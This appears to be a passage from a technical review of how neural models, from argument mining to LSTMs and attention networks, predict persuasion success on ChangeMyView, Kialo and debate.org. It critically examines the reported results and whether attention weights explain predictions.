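Hand labels cover too few comments to train a good model of persuasion, so a practical system has to identify the parts of an argument itself. Morio and colleagues trained a neural network to mark where each elementary unit begins and ends and to identify its type. Its F1 score was 0.81 for values but only 0.33 for facts and 0.16 for policies, which are both much rarer. The low score for facts would make it difficult to use this network to check the finding about early facts on a larger scale.

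In *AMPERSAND*, Chakrabarty, Hidey and colleagues (2020) set out to extract relations as well. They expanded the 2017 collection to 112 discussions and labelled relations within and between posts. Annotators reached an alpha of 0.61 on whether a relation exists and 0.63 on its type. Other researchers have reused the 2017 collection's labels for text from other websites.

The scheme distinguishes two ways of attacking an argument. Suppose someone claims that the political fringes are the biggest threat to global stability, because they have been in the past. A rebuttal attacks the claim, for instance by denying that there is any global stability to threaten. An undercutter attacks the step from the reason to the claim, for instance by saying that the past is no guide to the present.

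The AMPERSAND program works in four steps:

1. It classifies each proposition as a claim, a premise or neither.
2. It lists the possible relations. Within a post, a relation must start from a premise. Between posts, it must start from a claim.
3. It predicts whether each pair is related.
4. For pairs in different posts, it discards statements that are unlikely targets.

The program uses BERT, a language model already trained on 3.3 billion words of English. Since 112 discussions are too few to teach it much about argument, Chakrabarty and colleagues first trained it on examples that needed no manual labelling. They collected 4.6 million Reddit comments containing "IMO" or "IMHO" ("in my humble opinion"), and treated the sentence with the acronym as a claim and the next sentence as its premise. For relations between posts, they used 97,636 cases in which a user quoted part of someone's post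 and answered it. They also used the quotations to train a summariser to pick the five sentences in a post most likely to draw a response. A second classifier looks for discourse relations such as contrast, and the program treats a pair as related if either classifier does.

The first step reaches an F1 of 0.67 for claims and 0.73 for premises. Relations are much harder to predict because fewer than 5% of possible pairs are related. The last column below shows the F1 when the program receives the correct claims and premises, while the other columns use its own predictions.

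| Relations | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with correct parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a post | 0.155 | 0.702 | 0.254 | 0.272 |
| Within a post, same or next sentence only | 0.391 | 0.420 | 0.403 | 0.441 |
| Between posts | 0.175 | 0.740 | 0.283 | 0.305 |

Errors in the first step lower the final F1 by about 0.02 to 0.04. The loss is small mainly because the program makes many mistakes about relations even when the parts are correct. The test set has 120 relations between posts. At the rates in the table, the program would find about 89 of them and add roughly 420 that don't exist. A persuasion model that used this output to count how many of the OP's claims a challenger had addressed would count mostly errors.

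These figures also understate the difficulty of working from raw text, since people have already marked the boundaries of the propositions the program receives. The program also does not distinguish support from attack, which Chakrabarty and colleagues left out because most relations within a post are support and most between posts are attacks. A system that relied on this regularity would record the challenger's concession in the thread about nations as an attack. Some later systems use large language models for extraction, but they face the same problem if small labelling errors change the argument's structure.

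### Stories in almost a million comments

Labelling whole comments is easier than mapping their relations, and it allows much larger studies. *ARGUS* labels them for stories, which the categories of testimony and ethos cover only in part. Seven undergraduates read 620 posts and comments and decided whether each contained a story. They also rated six features from 1 to 5. Three concern the text: agency (characters who drive the action), event sequencing (the order of events in time) and world making (the construction of a setting). The other three concern the reader: suspense about what will happen, curiosity about missing details of the past, and surprise.

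Agreement on what counts as a story was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40. The annotators fell into two groups with higher internal agreement, 0.50 and 0.61, and some were consistently stricter than others. The researchers therefore kept the disagreement in the training data. If four of the seven annotators saw a story, the program was trained on that four-to-three split rather than on the majority label, "story". On 124 held-out texts, this version identified stories with an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for a version trained on majority votes. Scores for the narrative features ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, excluding world making, which was too rare to use.

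The researchers then applied these programs to almost a million comments. The table shows how the odds of a delta change when a feature increases by one standard deviation, with controls for length and for differences between individual challengers and OPs.

| Feature | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Curiosity | 1.82 |
| Suspense | 1.16 |
| Event sequencing | 1.06 |
| Agency | 1.03 |
| Surprise | 0.89 |

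The overall story score multiplies the odds by 1.57. All of these associations are statistically significant, but in a sample that large even a 3% change in the odds can be significant.

An earlier study by the same group, *Storytelling in Argumentative Discussions* (Nabhani, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2025), found almost no effect in the same archive. StorySeeker, an older story detector, found stories in 5.06% of comments with a delta and 4.63% of the rest. The difference is significant (p = 0.038), but its effect size is 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within discussions that produced a delta, delta winners told slightly fewer stories than the other participants. The estimated benefit of storytelling therefore depends heavily on how researchers detect and measure it.

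There are two reasons to be cautious about the larger estimate. First, the program was trained on unusual discussions and may misjudge ordinary ones. The 620 annotated texts came from the 100 discussions with the highest share of stories according to StorySeeker, and 43% of the texts contained a story, whereas StorySeeker found stories in fewer than 5% of comments in the whole archive. Second, the comments without a delta include brief asides and remarks addressed to people other than the OP, so a high curiosity score might partly indicate a developed reply to the OP. The control for length may not fully remove that difference. Comparing scores within matched pairs of replies would be a fairer test.

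The result for surprise also changes with the method. More surprise lowers the odds of a delta when the analysis uses the full range of scores, but when each feature is coded as present or absent, the presence of surprise multiplies the odds by 1.51. The researchers argue that the yes-or-no coding hides a decline at high levels of surprise. Another possibility is that surprise, suspense and curiosity tend to occur together, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects and can reverse the sign of one of them.

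## Models that read an argument in order

A count of claims and premises ignores their order. "Nations are arbitrary, but they are useful" and "Nations are useful, but they are arbitrary" contain the same words, yet the first ends with a defense of nations and the second with a concession that they are arbitrary. From about 2018, researchers tried to capture such differences with recurrent neural networks, which process text in sequence. Language models such as BERT have since replaced most of these networks, but the early experiments tested directly whether the order of an argument helps predict a delta.

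### Recurrent networks and attention

A recurrent network takes in one item at a time, such as a word or a sentence, and keeps a running summary called its state. At each step it combines the new item with the old state to produce the next one, so swapping two sentences changes the result. Simple recurrent networks tend to lose early information in long texts. The LSTM ("long short-term memory") reduces this problem with a memory cell c, which it updates at each step t:

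c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × g

Here g is the new content, and f and i are "gates" with values between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current item and its previous output. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, the cell carries earlier content forward almost unchanged, so a concession in the first sentence can still affect the prediction ten sentences later. Many models also run a second LSTM from the end of the text to the beginning and combine the outputs of the two.

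Attention sets how much each sentence contributes to the summary of the whole text. The network gives every sentence a score, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by the sum of the results so that the weights add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network learns from the training examples which sentences should score highly, without anyone marking the important ones.

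### From sentences to a prediction

Hidey and McKeown built a network of this kind for ChangeMyView. It represents each sentence of a reply with three vectors, or lists of numbers:

- The first is a weighted average of the sentence's word vectors. Words with related meanings have similar vectors.
- The second covers semantic frames, the types of event or relation that words evoke. "Agree", for instance, may evoke the frame Compatibility, which it shares with similar verbs.
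- The third stands for the discourse relation between the sentence and the one before it, such as cause or concession.

Existing programs supply the frames and the discourse relations. The discourse program also labels relations that aren't marked by a connective. The sequences of "but" and "because" in Tan and colleagues could not capture these. A further layer either lets the three vectors interact or passes them on unchanged. An LSTM then processes the sentences in both directions, attention combines its states into one vector, and a final layer turns this vector into a probability of success.

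Since each sentence is represented by the average of its word vectors, the network uses the order of the sentences but not the order of the words within them. It also leaves out anything after the 32nd word of a sentence or the 40th sentence of a post.

A second version takes the original post into account. It condenses the post into a single vector, attaches this to every sentence of the reply, and calculates the attention weights. The resulting summary of the reply serves as a "memory" for another pass, in which the weights can change. Three passes worked best. (Jo, Poddar and colleagues (2018), in *Attentive Interaction Model*, applied attention to the post itself to find reasoning that a challenger could attack.)

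### How much order adds

The table compares these networks with a bag of words and with the twelve interplay features, which measure the words a reply shares with the post. The two middle columns show the AUC for influence prediction, and the last two show accuracy on the 807 matched pairs from Tan and colleagues.

| Model | Influence, root reply | Influence, full path | Pairs, root reply | Pairs, full path |
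|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.689 | 0.728 | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Words, with sentences in order | 0.705 | 0.751 | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Words, frames and discourse relations, in order | 0.708 | 0.755 | 67.5% | 71.5% |
| Interplay features alone | 0.748 | 0.767 | 65.2% | 69.2% |
| Words, frames, relations and memory of the post | 0.749 | 0.773 | 67.7% | 71.6% |
| The same with interplay features | 0.795 | 0.821 | 69.0% | 71.9% |

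Sentence order helps modestly. When Hidey and McKeown replaced the LSTM in the third model with a weighted average of the sentences, AUC on full paths fell from 0.755 to 0.732, little better than a bag of words. Removing attention lowered AUC by about 0.01, and removing the layer that mixes the three vectors lowered it by about 0.005. They conclude that the ordering of arguments is crucial to persuasion, which is a strong claim to base on a difference of about 0.02. An LSTM can also track how many sentences it has processed, so some of the gain may come from length. Training the same network on shuffled sentences would be a cleaner test of order.

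Explicit labels for frames and discourse relations add even less, together raising the AUC on full paths by 0.004 over words alone. A network given only the discourse relations reached an AUC of 0.636 and an F1 of 0.435, compared with an F1 of about 0.41 from predicting success for every reply in the test set. The labels carry some information, but most of it seems to be available from the words already. Errors by the labelling programs may hide a larger benefit.

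Twelve simple measures of word overlap predict influence about as well as the network with a memory of the post. Combining the two raises the AUC to 0.821, about five points above either alone, so each must contain information that the other lacks. On the matched pairs, however, adding the interplay features to the network improves accuracy on full paths by only 0.3 points.

One possible reason for this contrast is that a model can do better at influence prediction by recognising OPs who are easy to persuade, which doesn't help when both replies answer the same post. The memory improves influence prediction but hardly affects the pairwise results, and Hidey and McKeown suspect a similar reason. It may be learning about the post rather than about how the reply answers it.

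Even so, 69.0% on root replies is well above the roughly 60% that Tan and colleagues obtained from length, and above the 64.5% that Labruna and colleagues' best system reached on the same pairs in 2026. Malleability remained difficult to predict. From the original post alone, the network with all three kinds of vector reached an AUC of 0.572, compared with 0.533 for a bag of words.

### Comparison with human readers

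To find out how hard the task is for people, Hidey and McKeown recruited untrained annotators online to judge arguments from 200 discussion threads. For each thread, the annotators read the original post and, in random order, a winning and a losing full path. They judged whether the OP would find each argument convincing, then chose the better of the two. They had to spend at least five minutes on each thread and justify every answer in at least 20 words.

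By majority vote, the annotators picked the winner 54.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the model. When judging arguments one at a time, the annotators were right 57.1% of the time and the model 63.0%. The eight language models in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* did about as well as these annotators, correctly judging 54% to 59% of the replies in a balanced set, although they saw different replies and only one from each challenger.

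The pairwise figure for humans is doubtful because it conflicts with the paper's breakdown by topic. The seven topics cover about 92% of the threads, and the pairwise scores on them, weighted by topic size, average about 69% for the annotators and 71% for the model. Even if the annotators had been wrong about every remaining thread, their overall accuracy would have been about 63%. Hidey and McKeown do not explain the difference. If the topic scores are correct, the model's advantage in the pairwise task almost disappears.

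The comparison also did not include experts. The annotators received no training, while the model had learned from thousands of labelled examples. Hidey and McKeown accept that someone skilled in persuasive writing might do very well, and they claim only that their model beat novices. A fairer human benchmark might use experienced ChangeMyView challengers, or let annotators study some labelled examples first.

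The topic scores suggest where such models do poorly, though some topics have only about a dozen threads. The annotators did better than the model on questions of government (76% to 64%), while the model did better on sociology (80% to 72%) and economics (72% to 50%). Replies about government often depend on facts. In one thread about "no confidence" votes, a challenger points out that Nevada has offered voters "none of these candidates" since 1975. A network trained only on forum posts has little basis for judging whether this is true or relevant.

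Hidey and McKeown also tested whether the model gives the most attention to the sentences that people consider important. A new group of annotators read 80 short replies, with five annotators for each. The model's most heavily weighted sentence was the annotators' first choice 32% of the time and their second choice 35% of the time. Always choosing the opening sentence would have matched their first choice 20% of the time. In a losing reply about the cost of college, the weights on all six sentences were nearly equal, ranging from 0.15 to 0.19. Attention weights may help show what influenced a prediction, but they are a poor explanation of why an argument succeeded.

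### Argument structure on a debate site

The discourse relations in Hidey and McKeown's network link neighbouring sentences but do not identify claims or the reasons for them. Li, Durmus and Cardie (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion*, added this information for debates on debate.org. In each debate, two users took turns arguing for and against a proposition, and other users voted on who "made more convincing arguments". Unlike a ChangeMyView challenger, a debater could therefore win without changing the opponent's mind.

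Li and colleagues extracted the structure with a program from *Argument Mining with Structured SVMs and RNNs* (Niculae, Park and Cardie, 2017). The program labels each statement as a reference, testimony, fact, value or policy, and predicts which statements support which others. It uses a factor graph, a network that connects unknown quantities through scoring rules. The unknowns here are the type of each statement and whether each possible link exists.

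Some rules score the type of a single statement or a single link between statements. Some score combinations, so the program can learn that testimony often supports a policy but a fact rarely supports testimony. Other rules exclude invalid structures, such as two statements that support each other. The program then searches for the set of types and links with the highest total score. A decision about one statement can therefore change the label of another, which would not happen if the program classified each statement separately.

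Links were still hard to find. Niculae and colleagues trained and tested the program on 731 public comments about proposed rules for debt collection in the United States. Only about 3% of the pairs of statements in the comments are linked, and the best F1 for links was 0.27, compared with about 0.73 for statement types. Li and colleagues applied the program to debates on many other subjects. When they checked the types of 1,098 sentences, about 64% of the program's labels matched the label given by at least one of two annotators.

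From this output, Li and colleagues calculated three sets of features for each debater's turn:

1. The first set records how often each type occurs and how often types follow one another. A turn against preschool, for example, consists of a policy followed by four values. It has four neighbouring pairs, of which one is policy–value (0.25) and three are value–value (0.75).
2. The second set records the same information for statements joined by support links, whether or not they are neighbours.
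3. The third set records the shape of the argument, such as several reasons for one conclusion or one reason for several conclusions.

The prediction model has two LSTMs. One processes BERT's representation of the text, and the other processes the structure features, turn by turn. Each produces a prediction, and the model learns how much weight to give each. Li and colleagues tested it on 2,606 debates, excluding ties and those decided by a single vote.

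| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common winning side | 62.6% |
| Text without structure features | 75.3% |
| Text with all structure features | 77.3% |
| Without sequences of types | 76.2% |
| Without linked types | 76.9% |
| Without argument shapes | 77.0% |

The structure features add two percentage points, or roughly 50 debates. Li and colleagues found the difference significant over ten runs (p = 0.0038). The test shows that the gain does not depend on one lucky run, but it is weaker evidence that the gain would hold for new debates. The sequences of types contribute the most. Removing either of the feature sets that depend on support links lowers the score by less than half a point, which is unsurprising because the program identifies those links so unreliably.

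More convincing debaters used more testimony, often between two value judgements, and more often supported their value judgements with facts. Less convincing debaters used more policy statements. Egawa and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between the types of statement in winning and losing ChangeMyView replies. The results may differ because the audiences differ and Li and colleagues had many more examples, but labelling errors may also contribute. Li and colleagues' program classified "we have the right to drive said vehicle" as testimony, which led the model to pick the wrong winner. If the program tends to label statements as testimony because they contain "we" or "I", part of the apparent benefit of testimony could come from pronouns.

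### Following the whole conversation

*Changing Views* (Dutta, Das and Chakraborty, 2019) extends the sequence from sentences to comments. One LSTM combines words into sentences, a second combines sentences into comments, and a third follows the chain of comments, including the OP's. The network also learns to predict each comment's Reddit score, on the assumption that popular comments are more likely to persuade. On 15,304 held-out chains, it reached an F1 of 0.79 and an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 and 0.65 without attention.

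These results are weak evidence about what makes an argument persuasive. The chains can include the comment in which the OP announces a change of view, so the network was partly detecting persuasion that had already happened. In one example from Dutta and colleagues, the OP wrote the sentence with the greatest attention weight, which contains the words "changed my view". The network also wrongly predicted success when an OP wrote phrases such as "you maybe correct but".

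They also tested how well the network could predict the outcome of chains of six to eleven comments from the opening comments alone. Its performance rose sharply between the fifth and seventh comments. This may be because the network had more of the argument to work with, or because the OP had begun to concede. A useful forecast would have to exclude the OP's reactions, or at least come with a measure of how much they contribute.

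Attention worked better for finding argumentative sentences. Dutta and colleagues compared the attention weights with hand labels in 20 threads. Of the sentences with a weight of at least 0.8, 88% were argumentative, but about half of all argumentative sentences had lower weights. Among the sentences above this threshold, 87% contained a premise and 39% a claim. Dutta and colleagues take this to mean that premises make an argument influential, but some of the difference arises because premises were nearly twice as common as claims in the labelled threads.

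Zeng and colleagues avoided the problem of the OP's reactions by giving their model only the challengers' words. The model divides the words in each turn into topic words and discourse words, which indicate a style of discourse such as questioning or quoting, and keeps a memory of both as the exchange continues. The full model picked the winning exchange 75.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70.7% without the memory, but only to 74.9% without the discourse words. Here too, following the sequence helped more than representing style explicitly.

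The overall accuracy may be too high, however. Zeng and colleagues paired every winning exchange with every suitable losing one from the same discussion, so a single exchange can appear in many pairs. They then split the data at random. Unless they kept all the pairs from a discussion together, the same exchange could have appeared in both the training and test data.

### Chains of claims on Kialo

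Forum comments mix arguments with jokes, questions and asides, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the preceding argument. Kialo, a debating website, makes this easier because its users build a tree of short claims, each supporting or opposing the claim above it, and vote on how much impact a claim has in that position. Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie (2019), in *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact*, collected 47,219 claims on 741 topics. They kept the 7,386 that had at least five votes and reasonable agreement among the voters, and trained models to classify them as impactful, of medium impact or not impactful.

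The votes don't record whether anyone changed their mind, and a voter may call a claim impactful because they already agree with it. But the votes do depend on context, so the same claim can receive different ratings in different parts of a tree.

BERT achieved an average F1 of 0.515 across the three classes when it received only the claim. Adding the claim directly above raised this to 0.540, which was not a significant improvement. Adding up to three preceding claims raised it significantly, to 0.560, and a fourth brought no further gain. The simplest method, joining the claims into one continuous text, worked best. With four preceding claims, processing them with a recurrent network gave 0.524, and combining them with attention gave 0.547. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the more complex methods had too many parameters for such a small dataset.

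Some claims have only the main thesis above them, so a model that accepts three preceding claims receives the same text about them as a model that accepts one. The three-claim model still scored higher on these claims, with an F1 of 0.549 compared with 0.515, so the longer chain can't account for all of the improvement. Durmus and colleagues think training on longer chains may teach a model to represent claims better in general. The scores varied by more than two points between runs, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

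Liu, Ou and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification*, added explicit discourse relations to the same task. Their model processes each claim together with its neighbour, then combines the results along the chain. It reached an F1 of 0.584, compared with 0.573 without the relation labels and 0.577 without the labels for support and opposition. The relation labels again added about one point, though the program that supplied them was right only 58% of the time on its own test set.

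Liu and colleagues also looked for sequences of relations that distinguish impactful claims. Giving an example was associated with impact, but the program labeled only 99 of more than 25,000 relations as examples. Two restatements in a row were among the ten strongest signs of an impactful claim, and also of an unimpactful one. The three clearest cases of this sequence all came from one discussion about an American politician, and voters had rated all three as not impactful. For this sequence, the topic may have mattered more than the order of the reasoning.

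## Models that match a reply to the original post

A reply can be well ordered and well supported and still fail because it answers a point the OP doesn't much care about. In the thread about nations, the challenger did not address the evidence about borders and argued only that nations are useful. Two models from 2018 are designed to capture such choices by comparing every sentence of a reply with every sentence of the post. In these models, argument structure depends partly on how the two texts relate.

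### Reasons an OP is ready to give up

Before designing their model, Jo and colleagues read discussions and compared comments that won a delta with those that didn't. Challengers often corrected details or minor points, which tended to fail even when the correction was valid. Successful challengers more often found gaps in the original poster's reasoning and offered another way to look at the issue.

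In one discussion, the OP calls DNA tests worthless, especially for dogs, and mentions a test that reported African ancestry the family didn't believe in. One challenger, who won a delta, explains that the genetic markers can mutate, so the tests are limited but not useless. Another, who didn't win one, argues that the family's beliefs about the grandparents don't rule out the result. The OP could accept this second argument and still distrust the tests. But the winning reply also grants part of the OP's complaint, so addressing the tests' reliability may not be the only reason it succeeded.

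An invented example separates the target from the quality of the reply. Suppose an OP wants the council to close the public library and gives three reasons:

1. Everything in the library is available online.
2. Hardly anyone borrows books any more.
3. The building costs £400,000 a year to run.

Reply A links to the council's accounts, which put the cost at £340,000. Reply B links to a council survey in which a fifth of visitors say they have no internet at home. Both replies are short, accurate and sourced. The OP can accept A's correction and still want the library closed, because £340,000 is also a lot of money. Reply B challenges the assumption that people can manage without the library. A model given only the replies has little information for ranking B above A.

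### The Attentive Interaction Model

Jo and colleagues use the term "vulnerable regions" for the sentences of a post that are most likely to change the OP's view when a challenger addresses them. Their Attentive Interaction Model learns from deltas alone to find these sentences, without anyone marking them. The model works in five steps.

An existing program encodes each sentence as a vector. A GRU, a recurrent network simpler than the LSTM, then processes the sentence vectors of each text in order. Let p(i) be the GRU's state at sentence i of the post and r(j) its state at sentence j of the reply. The post's title counts as its first sentence.

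**Vulnerability.** A small network g gives each sentence of the post a score, and attention converts the scores into weights as before:

a(i) = exp(g(p(i))) / Σₖ exp(g(p(k)))

Here exp(x) is e to the power x, and the sum runs over every sentence k of the post. The formula doesn't use the reply, so a sentence has the same weight whatever a challenger writes.

**Interaction.** Another network, h, compares each sentence of the post with each sentence of the reply:

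v(i, j) = h(p(i), r(j))

The result is a short list of numbers, three in the best version of the model. Ideally each number would measure one kind of interaction, such as disagreement, but the training data have no labels for these kinds.

**Summary.** For each sentence of the post, the model keeps the highest value that any sentence of the reply produces, separately for each of the three numbers. It then adds up the results using the vulnerability weights:

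u(i) = maxⱼ v(i, j)

u = Σᵢ a(i) × u(i)

The final layers turn u into a probability that the reply won a delta. Most versions also use the words and short phrases in the reply, giving more weight to those found in fewer texts.

In the library example, suppose the three reasons have vulnerability weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To keep the arithmetic simple, let v be a single number, 0.8 where a reply addresses a reason and 0.2 elsewhere. Reply A addresses the third reason, so its summary is 0.67 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.8, or about 0.25. Reply B addresses the first reason, so its summary is about 0.60. If all three reasons had equal weight, both summaries would be 0.40 and the model could not distinguish the replies.

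Taking the maximum makes sense because a challenger needs to answer a point only once. It also favors long replies, since every extra sentence is another chance at a high value. Jo and colleagues don't report how well length alone would predict their data.

### How much the comparison adds

Jo and colleagues used the discussions collected by Tan and colleagues, but included every comment that the OP answered, even those late in a discussion. This avoids treating a comment as a failure when the OP never read it. When an OP returned to a comment they had already answered and gave it a delta, the researchers credited the comment that the OP seemed to have read last.

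They divided the discussions into 20 topics and trained the model on the seven with the highest share of deltas, which include food, clothing and education. The training set has 42,710 pairs of post and comment, and the comment won a delta in 1,890 of them (4.4%). One test set has 7,356 pairs on the same seven topics, and another has 18,909 pairs on the other 13. Because deltas are rare, the training procedure penalises the model unless it gives a comment that won a delta a probability of winning at least 0.5 higher than one that didn't.

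The baseline is a logistic regression on the reply's words and phrases. The table shows the AUC for the main comparisons.

| Model | Same topics | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Reply's words, logistic regression | 0.709 | 0.696 |
| Reply's words and word overlap, logistic regression | 0.711 | 0.695 |
| Attentive Interaction Model, interactions only | 0.705 | 0.675 |
| Attentive Interaction Model, interactions and reply's words | 0.720 | 0.694 |
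| The same without attention | 0.695 | 0.681 |
| The same with attention and word overlap | 0.709 | 0.684 |
| Reply's final state only, no interactions | 0.696 | 0.676 |

The best version beats the baseline by 0.011 on familiar topics, a small but statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). Removing attention lowers the score by 0.025, which leaves the neural network below the baseline, a simple regression on the reply's words. Adding word overlap also lowers the score by 0.011, so design choices unrelated to vulnerability can matter as much as the improvement over the baseline.

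The advantage disappears on unfamiliar topics. Jo and colleagues expected vulnerability to depend partly on the topic, and a model might well learn which common arguments about food or clothing are weak without learning what makes a reason weak in general. Such a model would be less useful for advising challengers on which sentences to attack. Jo and colleagues also acknowledge that later comments may respond to something the OP said further down the thread rather than to the original post.

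### What the model marked as vulnerable

To test whether the weights identify the right sentences, Jo and colleagues sampled 30 posts from the test set, each with its first successful and first unsuccessful comment. A native English speaker chose the two sentences of the post that each comment most clearly addressed, without knowing which comment had succeeded or how the model worked. The sentences addressed by successful comments had a higher average weight than those addressed by unsuccessful ones (p < 0.05).

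This is the most direct evidence for the idea of vulnerable regions, and it is encouraging because the model had not trained on these posts. But it comes from 30 posts annotated by one person, and Jo and colleagues don't report the size of the difference. It also can't show that the choice of target caused the success, because skilled challengers may both choose central points and argue better.

The highlighted sentences don't fall into any clear category of argument. Jo and colleagues mainly report that the model ignores punctuation, bullet points and off-topic remarks, such as a request to "cmv" (change my view). In one post, the OP wants to remove trigonometry from the SAT, a US college admissions test. The model gives more weight to sentences about colleges and the sections of the test than to those about algebra and geometry. The winning reply argues that the OP's score closed off only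 the more selective colleges, while the losing reply says that school geometry includes trigonometry. The model gives them 7.3% and 3.9% probabilities of success, so it ranks them correctly but predicts that both will fail.

Jo and colleagues also report two cases in which the highlighting failed, one about photographing people in costume at conventions and the other about toilets. The model still gave the winning comment the higher probability in both cases, so it can evidently rank replies correctly for reasons other than the sentences it highlights.

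The interaction values are even harder to interpret. Jo and colleagues examined the 150 highest-scoring sentence pairs for each of the three values. In one set, 22% of the pairs contained a question to the OP, and in one set 23% contained a suggestion that the OP had missed something. Many pairs shared the same sentence, so a value may reflect only a feature of that sentence, such as being a question, and not how it relates to the post. They also tested whether the values reflect new information, which they measured roughly by how much the two sentences differ in topic. The only significant correlation was −0.04.

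The baseline's word weights are easier to interpret. Challengers who write "I" and "me" do better, while "you are" and questions such as "do you" are associated with failure. "Thanks", "delta" and "deltas" are also among the strongest signs of success. Jo and colleagues interpret "thanks" as politeness, but all three words would also appear in messages written after an award. If some of those messages remained in the data, they could have improved the results of every model that used the reply's words.

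### Aligning sentences in both directions

The Attentive Interaction Model weights the post before it considers the reply. Ji, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Argument-Level Interactions for Persuasion Comments Evaluation using Co-attention Model*, let each text affect the weights on the other. They treat every sentence as an argument, because informal posts are difficult to divide into claims and premises. For sentence i of the post and sentence j of the reply, with states p(i) and r(j), their network calculates an alignment score:

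A(i, j) = w · [p(i); r(j); p(i) ∘ r(j)]

The semicolons join the vectors end to end, ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and w is a list of learned weights. The dot multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. The scores form a grid with a row for each sentence of the post and a column for each sentence of the reply.

Converting each row into attention weights shows which parts of the reply best match a given sentence of the post, and converting each column shows the reverse. The network also condenses the post into one vector and uses it to weight the reply's sentences, without matching individual pairs. It combines the three results with word-overlap features to score the reply. Training pushes the winning reply's score at least one point above the losing reply's.

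Ji and colleagues tested the network on the root replies in the 807 matched pairs from Tan and colleagues.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word overlap alone | 63.59% |
| Sentence network alone | 63.34% |
| Sentence network with co-attention | 66.96% |
| Sentence network with word overlap | 68.08% |
| The same, with only the whole post weighting the reply | 69.95% |
| The same, with only rows of the grid | 70.07% |
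| The same, with only columns of the grid | 70.20% |
| The same, with all three kinds of attention | 70.45% |

Adding co-attention to a network that already uses word overlap raises accuracy by 2.4 points, which is about 19 more pairs correct. Ji and colleagues report that this gain is significant (p < 0.01). The full model also gets about 12 more pairs right than Hidey and McKeown's best model for root replies, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

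In the separate rows, weighting the reply by a summary of the whole post provides 1.9 of the 2.4 points. Adding both directions of the sentence-by-sentence grid brings only another half point, or four pairs. Most of the benefit may therefore come from finding the parts of a reply that are relevant to the post in general, rather than from matching sentences. That is a more modest result than finding the particular reason each part answers.

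The hand-labelled data give better evidence of matching. Ji and colleagues took 50 posts from the training set, each with a winning and a losing reply, and asked two annotators to link sentences in each reply to the sentences in the post that they addressed. A third annotator settled disagreements. The winning replies had 234 links in total, and the losing replies had 131. In the training set, winning replies are also longer, averaging 14 sentences compared with 11 for losing replies. If the sampled replies were of average length, the winning ones had about 0.33 links per sentence and the losing ones about 0.24, so length would explain only part of the gap.

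These counts fit the earlier finding that winning replies repeat a smaller share of the post's content words, since a challenger can answer a sentence without reusing its vocabulary. In the library example, reply B needs only the idea of being online to contest the first reason. The network's attention weights also ranked the linked sentence of the post first more often than the number of shared words did (22% of cases versus 18%). But with either method, the linked sentence was among the top five about 54% of the time.

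More labels might improve this matching. *Discrete Argument Representation Learning for Interactive Argument Pair Identification* (2019) gets them from challengers who quote a sentence of the post before answering it. Given a quotation, the model must pick the actual answer from five candidates. The other four are replies from elsewhere in the discussion. Quotations show which sentence a challenger chose to address, but not whether the OP was willing to change their mind about it.

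### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Both papers use attention weights to interpret their models, but a heat map of these weights over the OP's sentences may not explain a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them substantially should change the prediction. Neither was consistently true of the recurrent networks they tested.

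On film reviews, for example, they compared the attention weights with how sensitive the prediction was to each word. The rank correlation was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler network that doesn't mix information between words. In one negative review, they moved the weight from "waste" to "was" with almost no effect on the prediction. They suggest this happens because each recurrent state may contain information from the whole text. Similarly, the Attentive Interaction Model's state for one sentence also reflects the sentences before it, so a high weight on the SAT sentence about colleges doesn't necessarily mean that the useful information came from that sentence.

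Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention over whole sentences, which is closer to the ChangeMyView models. They set the highest sentence weight to zero and rescaled the rest, then did the same with a random sentence. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither change altered the classification, partly because several sentences can carry the same evidence, as when a review complains about a film more than once. When removing a single sentence did alter the classification, it was usually the top-weighted one, so the weights are informative but noisy.

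In the main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace changed the weights for each text separately, after training, and so never produced a working model that would choose those weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to use different weights, the models could still match the original predictions, though with less extreme changes to the weights. But a simpler network usually performed worse with the substitute weights than with the originals. On film reviews, its F1 was 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the substitutes. The original weights had therefore captured something useful about the words, even though other weights could produce the same predictions.

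Wiegreffe and Pinter also propose a preliminary test, which is to retrain the model with equal weight on every item and see whether it gets worse. If it doesn't, there is no point in using attention to explain it. The Attentive Interaction Model passes, since its AUC falls by 0.025 without attention. This shows that the weights help across many discussions, but it doesn't establish that a heat map of them explains any particular prediction.

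Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, show that attention weights calculated from a single text work like a gate that lets each item through to a greater or lesser degree. Making the weights equal during both training and testing lowered accuracy by about half a point on average on tasks with one text, but by far more on tasks that compare two texts. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 76% to 34%, about chance with three possible answers.

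By this reasoning, the vulnerability weights of Jo and colleagues are a gate, while the grid of Ji and colleagues is closer to the cases where attention matters most. But the large losses have a simpler cause. In the model behind the 34% figure, the second text can influence the answer only through the attention weights, so it has no influence when those weights are equal. Ji and colleagues' network also receives the sentences of both texts directly, and it loses only 2.4 points without co-attention. The grid may show which sentences are related, but the network can predict most outcomes without it.

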